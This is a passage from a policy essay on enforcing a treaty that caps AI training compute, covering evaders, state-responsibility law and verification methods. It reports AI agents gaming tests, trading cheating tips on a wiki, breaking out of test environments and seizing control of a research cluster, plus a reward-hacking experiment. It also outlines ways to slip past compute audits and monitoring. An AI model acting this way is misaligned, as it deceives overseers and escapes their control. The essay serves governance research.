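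The news took 92 days in all. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister complained the company took too long. His own officials took the last nine days, although they had no reason to protect OpenAI. If a treaty had required governments to report a laboratory's violation within a week, Australia would have had difficulty complying even after the laboratory had admitted the breach.

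Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported in October that OpenAI had discovered and disclosed two further incidents, which it rated critical, only months after they happened.

### How the agents' conduct compares with a human violation

Human decisions are easiest to see in how people responded to one incident. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how agents spent about two months exchanging tips on cheating in tests through a little-used programming site. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not fully address the claim about executives. It also argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents. If the employees are right, people at the company tried to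 hide an incident that nobody there had ordered.

OpenAI also controlled much of what outsiders could learn about the Hugging Face break-in. It invited three researchers from two nonprofits to investigate but set the terms. The researchers had a few days on site and could examine only about a week of events. A government investigating a suspected breach of a compute cap would need better access.

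As at the CIA and the Korean laboratory, the forbidden conduct happened during lawful work, and people lower down knew of it before their leaders did. The main difference is that no person chose to break the rule. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. The models were trying to complete tests staff had set, but had wrong information about where the tests ended. OpenAI's agents were mostly looking for answers to difficult test questions. A director who exceeds a compute cap knows about the cap and can weigh the gain against the chance of prison. That threat cannot deter an agent, but it can make the people responsible for the agent more careful.

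A deliberate violation by people would probably be harder to find in the records than one by AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct events because they had kept large numbers of transcripts, but an engineer hiding a training run could delete the logs or label the run as something else. The engineer would need colleagues to stay silent, however, while agents can act together without any employee knowing. The delays in 2026 are a fair guide to how long a breach might go unnoticed when nobody is hiding it, and a breach that staff conceal would probably go unnoticed for longer.

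A single violation could also be of both kinds. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrative control of one of its research clusters. They did not start a forbidden training run, but agents with similar control over a training cluster might extend a run past a cap to complete a task. The violation would then be unknown to both the government and the laboratory, which could truthfully tell the government that none of its staff had known.

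OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must normally pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A similar rule for a compute cap would reduce the damage from accidents, but it would help less if the people who answer the alerts were the ones violating the cap.

### Armed forces

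Armed forces have far more money than they would need for a training run that broke the treaty's limits. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, about 400,000 times the cost of a $2 million run. In 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which let its units order computing for secret work. In 2025 it gave four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is about the cost of renting chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, though the Pentagon intended the money for other work. Neither the United States nor China publishes a count of the AI chips its forces hold.

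A military unit would probably find skilled staff harder to get than money. Few officers could train an advanced model from scratch, so a unit would more likely have a contractor take an existing model and train it further on military data. Renting the computers for a run at the MIRI draft's post-training cap of 10²³ operations costs about $200,000. The programme manager, the contractor's engineers and perhaps the cloud provider would have to know what the run was, but the defence minister would not need to. The contractor might also assume that a military customer had permission, so a company that carefully obeyed the cap in its own work could break it for the army in good faith.

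A military or intelligence unit that broke the limits would gain a better tool for planning, intelligence analysis or cyber defence. Its officers could hope for promotion and a larger budget, and they might believe that an enemy was breaking the limits too. They might also think that the limits did not apply to them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and officers familiar with this exclusion might expect a treaty to contain a similar one.

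A commander who wanted to hide a run could classify it, which would keep out most auditors and nearly all foreign inspectors. But armed forces rotate officers every few years, and a successor who had no part in the decision may be less willing to continue it.

### Intelligence agencies

An intelligence agency can hide a purchase better than an army unit can, because it routinely runs front companies and secret budgets. The main American intelligence budget exceeds $70 billion a year, and renting the computing power for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 0.3 per cent of that. Agencies that break codes also employ mathematicians and computer scientists who could learn to train models. An agency could compartment the project so that only the technical team, a security officer and one or two managers knew about it.

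*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the most detailed relevant proposal, though it is written for a hypothetical project in which the United States government directly controls the development of human-level AI. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that technical teams would learn of dangers first and that news would not reach leaders reliably unless the project required it. The teams would therefore report at regular intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Staff could object through a protected channel, and a board of experts would have binding authority over new training runs.

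Her precedent for urgent reports is CRITIC, a system the American government set up in 1959 to carry warnings to the president. In its first year it cut the delivery time for critical intelligence from nine and a half hours to less than one. CRITIC sped up warnings from officials who wanted the president to know. An agency that wanted to keep training would not send the message, so the board and the protected channel for objections matter more for unsanctioned violations, although both depend on the leadership knowing that the project exists.

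Intelligence agencies may also help to decide what the rules cover. A presidential order of June 2026 gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the power to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using tests that may be classified. Although the order concerns voluntary testing, a government enforcing a treaty would probably turn to the same experts, because few others could judge a classified model. The NSA could then be interpreting a limit that also applied to its own work, as CIA chemists did with Nixon's order.

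An intelligence agency that broke the limits would gain a tool for hacking foreign computers or sorting intercepted messages. It would also have an unusually good argument for cheating, because leaders rely on it to tell them whether foreign countries comply. The agency could justify its own project by citing secret reports that a rival had one. Soviet officials defended their germ weapons programme in much the same way.

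### Which limits would be easiest to evade

Proposals would restrict AI training, chip holdings, research and deployment. How a limit could be evaded depends on which of these it covers, as well as on who is evading it.

| Limit | What a unit needs to break it | How it could describe the work |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A share of a lawful cluster for days or weeks | Testing, or maintenance of an older model |
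| Chip holdings | Chips missing from the inventory | Ordinary computing, or somebody else's chips |
| Research | A few people and a small experiment | Safety research |
| Deployment | A finished model and staff who use it | Internal trials |

The boundary between training and testing would be especially hard to police. In a common form of training, a model attempts thousands of tasks and the software then adjusts it to favour the successful attempts. In a test, the model attempts similar tasks but the software does not adjust it. The chips do much the same work in both cases, so measuring their power use is not a reliable way to tell training from testing.

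Companies also watched tests less closely than other work in 2026. OpenAI monitored many training runs but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic admitted that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Both companies have since extended their monitoring. A treaty that exempted all testing would steer violators towards the activity that developers had recently supervised least.

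A unit might also split a large training run into stages. Three runs of 9 × 10²³ operations each stay below the general cap of 10²⁴, but if each one continues from the last, the final model has been trained with 2.7 × 10²⁴. Under the MIRI draft, the second and third stages would count as post-training, which has a lower cap of 10²³, so both would exceed it. Inspectors would still have to discover that the three runs trained the same model.

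Limits on chips leave less room for argument because an inspector can count servers without deciding what they are for. These limits would work well against an army unit or a startup that first had to acquire chips, although smugglers could supply some chips. But they would do little to stop a team inside a company that lawfully owned a million chips, since the team could break the training cap without acquiring more.

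A limit on research would be the easiest to break and the hardest to define. In 2026 Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model would take harmful actions to raise its score, while models from Anthropic's normal training did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment was useful safety research and helped explain the summer's incidents, but it required making a dangerous model on purpose. A ban would stop such work unless it included an exemption, and a violator could exploit the exemption by describing a forbidden experiment in almost the same words.

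Limits on deployment are easy to check when a company sells a model to the public, because competitors and inspectors can try it, but much harder to check when 50 employees, or the analysts in one agency, use it in secret. Internal use may also be the most valuable to a violator, because the model can help develop its successor.

### Why large secret projects would be hard

The argument against worrying too much is that advanced models need resources that are difficult to hide, so only small, limited violations are easy. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month takes 100,000 H100 chips. At the price in the MIRI draft, they would cost about $3 billion. With servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A general or laboratory director acting alone could not build a data centre of that size unnoticed.

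Verification research relies on this scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and three of its six proposed layers of checks (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence) depend on the large workforce involved. The chance of exposure rises quickly with the number of people who know. If each person independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 26 per cent for a team of 30 and over 99 per cent for a team of 500.

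People who share a workplace and an employer do not decide independently whether to reveal a secret, and some large secrets last. The Soviet germ programme involved thousands of people, but only a small fraction officially knew its purpose, and the state could punish anyone who talked. A laboratory director who is deceiving the government cannot threaten staff as severely. OpenAI employees spoke to Reuters about the wiki within weeks, despite the pressure they described.

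This argument applies most strongly to a military unit or agency trying to build an advanced model from nothing. It is much weaker for a team inside a leading company, because the company already has a data centre that outsiders expect to be busy. Satellite images can show that 100,000 chips are running but not whether 1,000 of them are training a forbidden model. OpenAI's unreleased research model shows that even a large model can run in a well-known company's facilities without the public knowing.

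Fewer people may also be needed as AI systems take over more of the programming and experiments. If five people could do the work of the 30, the same calculation would put their chance of exposure in a year at only 5 per cent.

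## When a state answers for its firms and agencies

Suppose a team of five trains a forbidden model and a foreign government finds out. That government can invoke the treaty only against another state, so it must show that the state itself broke the treaty. It can argue that the training run was legally the state's own act, or that the state failed in a separate duty to stop it.

The argument that the run was the state's own act depends on attribution, the legal rule for deciding whether an act counts as the state's. The standard rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, spent decades drafting. The Articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them. But the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, treats the central articles as customary law, which binds states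 even if they haven't signed a treaty.

### Agencies and officials

Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state. An organ can be a ministry, a court, an army unit or a province's computing centre, and its rank makes no difference. In 1999 the ICJ reminded the United States that even the governor of Arizona had to comply with the country's international obligations.

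Under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state also answers for officials who exceed their powers or disobey orders while acting in an official capacity. In the 1920s, a claims commission applied this rule to two Mexican officers who had tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire and, when that failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. The commission held Mexico responsible even if the officers had acted outside their powers, because they had used their rank and the means it gave them.

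For an agency, all five grades of approval lead to the same legal result. If an intelligence service trains a model past the cap, the state is in breach even if the president had forbidden the run in writing. The Spanish government explained the reason for such a rule in 1898. Without it, states could abuse the excuse that an official acted without orders, because there is usually no practical way to prove whether that is true.

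By the same rule, if the CIA had still held its saxitoxin after the Biological Weapons Convention's deadline for destroying it, the United States could not have used Richard Helms's order to end the agency's toxin programme as a defence.

The state does not answer for what officials do as private individuals. An army engineer who trains a model at home on rented chips is acting privately. An engineer who secretly uses the army's cluster to train a model for a friend's startup is harder to classify. Caire's killers also misused what the army had given them, but they did so while acting as officers.

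### Contractors and state-owned companies

Article 5 covers private bodies that the law empowers to exercise public authority. If a railway company has its own police force, the state answers for the force's arrests but not for the company's ticket sales. Similarly, a government might authorize a cloud provider to license its customers' training runs under the treaty. Under Article 5, the state would then answer for a licence that the provider knowingly gave to an illegal run, but not for an illegal run that the provider carried out for its own product.

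Most defence contractors sell a service and have no public authority. Article 8 attributes their conduct to the state if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If an army programme manager tells a contractor to train past the cap, the training run is an act of the state even if the minister did not know about it, because the manager is part of a state organ.

The state's responsibility is less clear if the contract asks only for a better translation model and the contractor decides to exceed the cap to deliver it. A state that gives lawful instructions is not normally responsible if a private company carries them out unlawfully. Lawyers would argue over whether the extra training was part of the job or clearly went beyond it.

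The law treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public authority or the state used its ownership to bring about the act. The Chinese company that sold ring magnets to Pakistan belonged to a state corporation, but that would not by itself have made the sale an act of China. A government could therefore reduce its legal exposure by moving risky AI work from a ministry into a company, as long as nobody could show that officials were directing it.

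### Private laboratories

A private laboratory's secret run normally counts as an act of the state only if the government was heavily involved. The leading case concerns the contras, rebels whom the United States armed, trained and paid to fight the government of Nicaragua in the 1980s. In 1986 the ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support and for operations that its agents had directed, but not for the contras' abuses in general. To establish responsibility for those abuses, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred.

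By that standard, a government that gives a laboratory contracts, cheap electricity and most of its chips is not responsible for a run the laboratory hides unless an official directed that run.

The court applied the same test in a much graver case. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) records the court's finding that Bosnian Serb forces committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, where they killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men. Serbia had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support, and could have greatly limited their options by withdrawing it. The court still decided that the massacre was not Serbia's act, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia gave the instructions or had effective control of the operation.

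In 1999, a UN war crimes tribunal had used a looser test, "overall control", under which a state can answer for an organized armed group if the state helps to plan and supervise the group's operations in general. The ICJ declined to adopt this test for state responsibility. The difference could matter if government officials help to write a laboratory's yearly research plan and the laboratory then carries out a secret run. If a court extended the looser test to companies, the state might answer for that run. Under the stricter test, the accuser would have to show that the officials had directed it.

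A state's responsibility can also be hard to prove. For charges of exceptional gravity, the ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence both that the act occurred and that it is attributable to the state. A breach of a compute threshold would ordinarily be a lesser charge, but the MIRI draft presumes that unauthorized training aims at superintelligence. Although this presumption is meant to make enforcement easier, an accused state could argue that it makes the charge grave enough to require the highest standard of proof, which might make attribution harder to establish.

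### When a government adopts the violation

Under Article 11, a private act becomes an act of the state if the state later acknowledges it and adopts it as its own.

The model case began in November 1979, when Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Later that month, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities went along with him. In *Case Concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980), the ICJ did not treat the seizure itself as an act of Iran, but it held that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Khomeini and the other authorities had endorsed it. The court also ordered Iran to release the hostages immediately.

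Suppose a government finds that a laboratory has trained a forbidden model. If the government passes the model to its intelligence service and lets the laboratory keep improving it, this looks much like Khomeini's decision to continue the occupation. Only praising the engineers would probably not count as adoption, which takes more than verbal approval.

A state that shields an offender does not necessarily adopt the offender's conduct as its own either. Pervez Musharraf pardoned A. Q. Khan while insisting that the state had never authorized Khan's sales, which is close to the opposite of adopting them. A government that refuses to extradite a laboratory's director can likewise deny that it authorized the director's actions.

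This narrow definition would help an AI treaty by giving a government's lawyers less reason to advise against reporting a violation. A government that uses an incident channel to report "one of our laboratories exceeded the cap and we have stopped it" has acknowledged a fact without adopting the act. Its lawyers would probably still want to check the wording, because a state can accept responsibility even for something it regrets and tried to prevent.

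### The duty to take reasonable care

Even when a violation is not the state's act, the state may have broken its duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable steps to prevent and punish harmful acts by people and firms under its control.

The ICJ set out the basis of this duty in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, when it held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them because Albania kept a close watch on the strait. The court held that Albania should therefore have warned approaching ships.

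At least for genocide, a state cannot escape its duty to prevent through wilful blindness, though the word "knowingly" might suggest that it could. In the Srebrenica judgment, the court held that the duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The state must then do what is reasonably within its power, and the more influence it has over the people concerned, the more it must do. Serbia had great influence over the Bosnian Serbs and did nothing, so the court found that it had broken this duty even though the genocide was not its own act.

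A minister who told staff not to pass on a laboratory's audit would do badly under this standard, since the audit was available and any ordinary minister would have read it. Due diligence also covers some cases in which a state shields violators, because a state that makes no serious effort to investigate and prosecute has failed in its duty to punish.

One weakness of the standard for an AI treaty is that the penalty may be small. The ICJ ordered no compensation for Srebrenica, because Bosnia had not shown that the massacre would have been averted if Serbia had tried to stop it. A government that ignored warnings about a laboratory could similarly argue that the engineers would have hidden the run anyway.

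The other weakness of the duty of care is that a government that meets it is not responsible for a violation. If the government inspected a laboratory properly but the engineers fooled its inspectors, a forbidden model would exist and no state would have broken its duty. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear even one successful project, so they would want the treaty to go further than the general law.

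### How older treaties close the gap

States can agree on stricter rules than the general ones. Four older instruments show how much they have been willing to accept.

| Instrument | What a state must do about private parties |
|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967), Article VI | Bear responsibility for private as well as government activities in space; authorize and continually supervise the private ones |
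| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article IV | Take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent banned work on its territory or under its control |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article VII | Make banned work a crime, including for its citizens abroad; set up a national authority; report its laws; help other members with legal cases |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Adopt and enforce effective laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; control related materials and exports |

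The Biological Weapons Convention lets each state choose its own measures and creates no body to check them. In 1990, fifteen years after the treaty took effect, Soviet officials were still telling foreigners that they were considering a law to make individuals criminally liable. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more specific and requires each state to pass such a law. With one in place, West German prosecutors would have had a fitting charge against Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen.

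The Outer Space Treaty is the strictest of the four. On the usual reading, a state would be in breach if one of its private companies put a nuclear weapon into orbit, even if the state had supervised the company carefully. Governments can accept this because only a few hundred rockets reach orbit each year, every launch is visible, and each needs a licence. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to training runs on very large clusters, which are also few and expensive. Governments would find the rule much harder to accept for runs on a hundred chips, since they could not supervise every company able to rent that many.

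Resolution 1540 has the widest reach because it binds every UN member, including states that never joined the weapons treaties. The Security Council adopted it in April 2004, less than three months after Khan's televised confession. Pakistan had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Khan's sales could not have put it in breach of that treaty, no matter who authorized them.

The resolution also usefully defines a "non-State actor" as any person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of a state. This arguably includes a government scientist who sells secrets without permission. A similar resolution on AI could bind countries outside the treaty if neither the United States nor China vetoed it. But the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 cannot punish anyone, and many governments have been slow to pass the laws the resolution requires.

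### What the MIRI drafts would require

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* borrows from several of these models, and its duties are stricter for some limits than for others. Each party must "ensure" that every large chip cluster is in a declared facility, "prohibit and prevent" banned research, and "not permit" training runs above the caps. For smaller sets of chips, a party need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor how owners sell and combine them.

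Suppose a laboratory secretly uses 1,000 chips for a training run that exceeds the cap. If the chips are in a declared facility, the government can say that it banned such runs, inspected the site and never permitted this one. If they are in an undeclared warehouse, the government has also failed to "ensure" that the cluster was declared, which seems to be a breach however hard it tried.

A firm's violation of an AI treaty may not count as a violation by its state. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered the duties of states that sponsor private companies to mine the deep seabed. These states must "ensure" that the companies obey the rules. The judges held that this requires a state to have adequate laws and do its best to enforce them, but does not make it liable every time a company breaks the rules. Courts could well interpret an AI treaty in the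 same way. If negotiators want a state to answer for every violation by its firms, they will have to say so plainly in the treaty, as the Outer Space Treaty comes close to doing.

The draft is more detailed about domestic enforcement than the Biological Weapons Convention is. Each party must have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers, provides a secure way to report accidental discoveries, and penalizes people who do restricted research. The penalties must be severe enough to deter, and the state must amend its laws if necessary. The duty to punish, however, covers only research. The draft also bans oversized training runs and undeclared clusters but does not expressly require criminal penalties for them, so a state could set a trivial fine for an oversized run and claim to have complied.

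The draft also has no express equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on citizens abroad. An engineer who moved to a country outside the treaty to train a model there would be hard to prosecute at home. One partial remedy, suggested in a footnote, is to treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. An international court might then be able to try the engineer even if a government refused to, but it would still need some government to make the arrest.

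The draft goes further on whistleblowers. It requires parties to prevent retaliation, voids contracts that forbid disclosure, and counts any mistreatment of a whistleblower as a violation of the treaty. If a laboratory fired an engineer for reporting a hidden run, its government could therefore be brought before the treaty's council.

The second draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives the United States and China a larger role by making them the first members of the council that runs the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect police and intelligence agencies in the member countries to help find existing chips, a task at which a willing government has advantages over foreign inspectors. But the two countries where most leading laboratories work would also decide what to do about violations.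 Each might be lenient with the other's laboratories in return for the same treatment. Agencies searching for chips might also be slow to report a cluster of their own.

Both drafts allow for a violator that is not a state. Under the *Tentative Draft*, parties may take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, against "a State or other actor" that is pursuing superintelligence. This fills the gap that due diligence leaves, because other parties could act even if the host government had done nothing wrong. Any military strike would still hit the host state's territory, so its government would have a strong reason to shut the laboratory down itself, if it had the legal power.

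### European powers and the research exemption

The European Union has the most developed powers over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and fine them up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

The Commission is already looking at the summer's break-ins by AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave it documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Formal investigations of both companies could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission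 says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Under the AI Act, a company with sales of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, about 150 times the cost of renting chips for a run at the MIRI draft's general cap. But it is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts testing outside the law. But Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

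The outcome will be a good indication of whether European law could enforce a limit on training. A laboratory that broke the limit would do so before releasing the model, and might never release it. If the Commission cannot act on a break-in that happened during testing and had outside victims, it probably cannot act on a secret training run that had none.

The AI Act also sets no cap on training compute. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk and requires the developer to notify the Commission, but the developer may go ahead. That threshold is ten times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. Both companies under scrutiny are American, so the Commission's leverage over them comes mainly from their wish to sell in Europe. It would have little leverage over a foreign laboratory that sold nothing there.

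### American and Chinese powers

The United States has no general law that would let it stop a training run. The executive order of June 2026, which made testing voluntary, disclaimed any licensing requirement. Even so, the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, as Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

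The episode shows that an American administration can act quickly against a leading developer when it wants to. It is weaker evidence that an administration could enforce a training cap. Officials knew about the models because Anthropic had announced them, but they would first have to find a hidden training run. A company could also go to court to challenge the use of export law against a run that never leaves the country.

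Three proposals before Congress would provide a firmer basis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so it would not cover a model that a company keeps for itself. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would come closest to what a treaty needs, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

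The *Tentative Draft* would give each party 120 days to find all its large chip clusters and bring them under monitoring. A government that signed before it had the necessary laws could miss that deadline and be in breach even if no laboratory had cheated. AI laws can take much longer than 120 days to take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months, and the European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act for general-purpose AI models start two years after the Act entered into force.

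China's government has promised legislation but has not yet passed a general AI law. In November its economic planning agency said it would speed up work on AI laws and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards could cover training. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt organisations that develop models without offering them, so they leave much the same gap as Europe's research exemption.

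Chinese officials depend less on such statutes than Western officials do. In 2022 the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion after an investigation that kept its app out of Chinese app stores for a year. A government that can do this to one of its best-known companies could probably shut down a laboratory. The cases of Karl Lee and the ring magnets suggest that its willingness to look for violations and act on a rival's complaint is more doubtful than its power to stop them.

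### Exemptions for armed forces and intelligence agencies

A civilian regulator in any of these places would have trouble overseeing military and intelligence agencies. The AI Act excludes military and national security systems, so the Commission cannot police them under it. An office in the US Commerce Department would be poorly placed to inspect the National Security Agency. The Chinese army answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, so a ministry enforcing an AI law could not simply send inspectors to a base.

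A state cannot excuse a treaty violation by citing an exemption in its own law. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal, citing its neutrality orders. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this defence in 1923, because Germany had promised in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the canal open and could not cancel that promise with a domestic order.

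The same reasoning would apply to a compute threshold. If the treaty had no military exemption but the national law did, an army unit could lawfully exceed the cap under national law and still put its state in breach of the treaty. Attribution is also strictest for the army, since the state answers for everything it does in an official capacity. A government can defend itself over a private laboratory by showing that it took reasonable care, but not over its own forces. It therefore has more reason to give an inspector access to its bases than to any company, although the laws now in force or under discussion mostly start with companies.

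## Finding a violation and judging whether the state ordered it

Foreign inspectors lack a host government's police, courts and tax records, so an honest host would be their most useful ally. But even an honest government can give them false information, because it bases its declarations on what its firms and agencies tell it. Inspectors therefore have to look for errors the government doesn't know about, even when they trust it.

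Published verification plans are mostly designed to catch a government that cheats. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers the case where chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users may all be colluding under state direction. Inspectors then need their own power sensors, for instance, because they cannot trust the counters built into the chips. A laboratory deceiving its own government has far fewer accomplices. It rarely controls its chip supplier, cloud provider or electricity company, so inspectors can compare those companies' records with the laboratory's.

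*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers possible violations by secret state projects, established companies that generally obey the law, and academics or other researchers with few resources. Inspectors know where the companies are but have trouble supervising them, because much of the companies' lawful work resembles forbidden research. With small groups of researchers, the main difficulty is learning that they exist.

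*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods partly by whether the suspected country has to agree to them. The table makes a similar distinction.

| Method | What outsiders can do alone | What a willing host government adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Use makers' sales figures and trade data | A register of serial numbers, customs files and company accounts |
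| Finding hidden data centres | Study satellite images | Electricity bills, low-altitude flights and searches |
| Inspecting known data centres | Almost nothing | Entry at short notice |
| Checking computing workloads | Almost nothing | Logs, meters and repeat runs |
| Intelligence | Spy and intercept messages | Police powers and court orders |
| Staff reports | Receive defectors and anonymous tips | Protection, rewards and penalties for retaliation |

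### Counting chips

Chip accounting starts from the number of chips that factories have made and tries to find an owner and a location for each one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI to show how many chips outside researchers have traced. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in Chinese hands, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

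Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has traced only about 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking just for large sites. A willing government could do much better by making owners register every chip by serial number, comparing the register with customs files and company accounts, and sending officers to any address where the numbers don't match.

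New chips are easier to track than existing ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a data centre. A state might one day evade this by building a secret chip factory, though Koopmanschap and Barten think that is not feasible today. A laboratory or an army unit could not build one, so tracking new chips should work especially well against violators that lack their government's support.

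A government also needs time to learn what its own firms hold. Scher and colleagues discuss a staged start, in which owners would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those with more than 10,000 within the following thirty days. This would make an honest government less likely to sign a false declaration in the first week, but it would give the owners of smaller clusters several weeks to hide them.

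Inspectors who counted every chip correctly would still miss a team that secretly trained a model on chips its company had declared, because all the chips would still be there.

### Searching for hidden clusters

Satellites can find a large data centre without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about ten megawatts of power and usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

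A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a twelve-metre shipping container. Satellites would probably miss both, although either could exceed one of the MIRI draft's training caps within a month.

Electricity records can help with smaller sites, but an outsider would have to steal them. A hundred chips draw about 100 kilowatts, no more than many of the millions of commercial customers in the United States. Data centres stand out somewhat because they use nearly as much power at night as during the day. Cold stores and telephone exchanges do too, but a national tax office could check whether a customer with this pattern owns a cold store.

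Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. This worry applies mainly to states. Wasil and colleagues describe concealment methods such as building underground and placing a data centre inside a power station. To do either, a company would need the cooperation of permitting officials, contractors and a power supplier, and would have to mislead them all.

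When inspectors suspect a building, they need to get inside before anyone removes the chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections that a member state cannot refuse, though no member has ever requested one. An honest government could arrange a search within hours, but an official friendly with the laboratory might warn it. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve warrants. This would reduce the risk of a tip-off if few local officials learned of the warrant in advance.

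### Checking what the chips compute

Outsiders can learn very little about what the chips in a known data centre are doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that unilateral methods are of limited use for enforcing rules about computation. Inspectors need whoever runs the data centre to cooperate, and a government can compel a private company to do so.

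One way to detect undeclared computing jobs resembles a financial audit. The company declares every job that its chips have run. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of those jobs on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. They then use power meters to estimate the data centre's total computing and compare this with the declared jobs. A large difference suggests that the company left a job out.

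The check works only if the hidden run is larger than the measurement error. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and the meters are accurate to within 3 per cent. A team could then use 3,000 chips without causing a clear discrepancy, and would exceed the general cap in about ten days. In a data centre with 1,000 chips, the same error would hide only 30. The audit is therefore weakest at the big companies, where a disobedient team could most easily carry out a secret run.

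Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could answer users' questions but not exchange data fast enough to train a large model with other groups. Inspectors would not need to read anybody's code. But 128 H100s working alone would still pass the post-training cap in about 23 days, although passing the general cap would take them more than seven months.

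A violator could also divide a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a suspicious total. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution. A national regulator is well placed to solve it because it can demand customer records from every provider in the country and look for a common source of payment. It would need help from abroad if some providers were foreign.

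Daley also points out that laboratories, cloud companies and intelligence agencies would carry out much of the treaty, and that each has its own secrets. The records that prove compliance may also reveal how a laboratory trains its models or how much computing power an army can mobilize. Even an innocent laboratory or agency therefore has a reason to resist inspection, and its government may know too little to tell whether the organization is hiding a violation or a trade secret.

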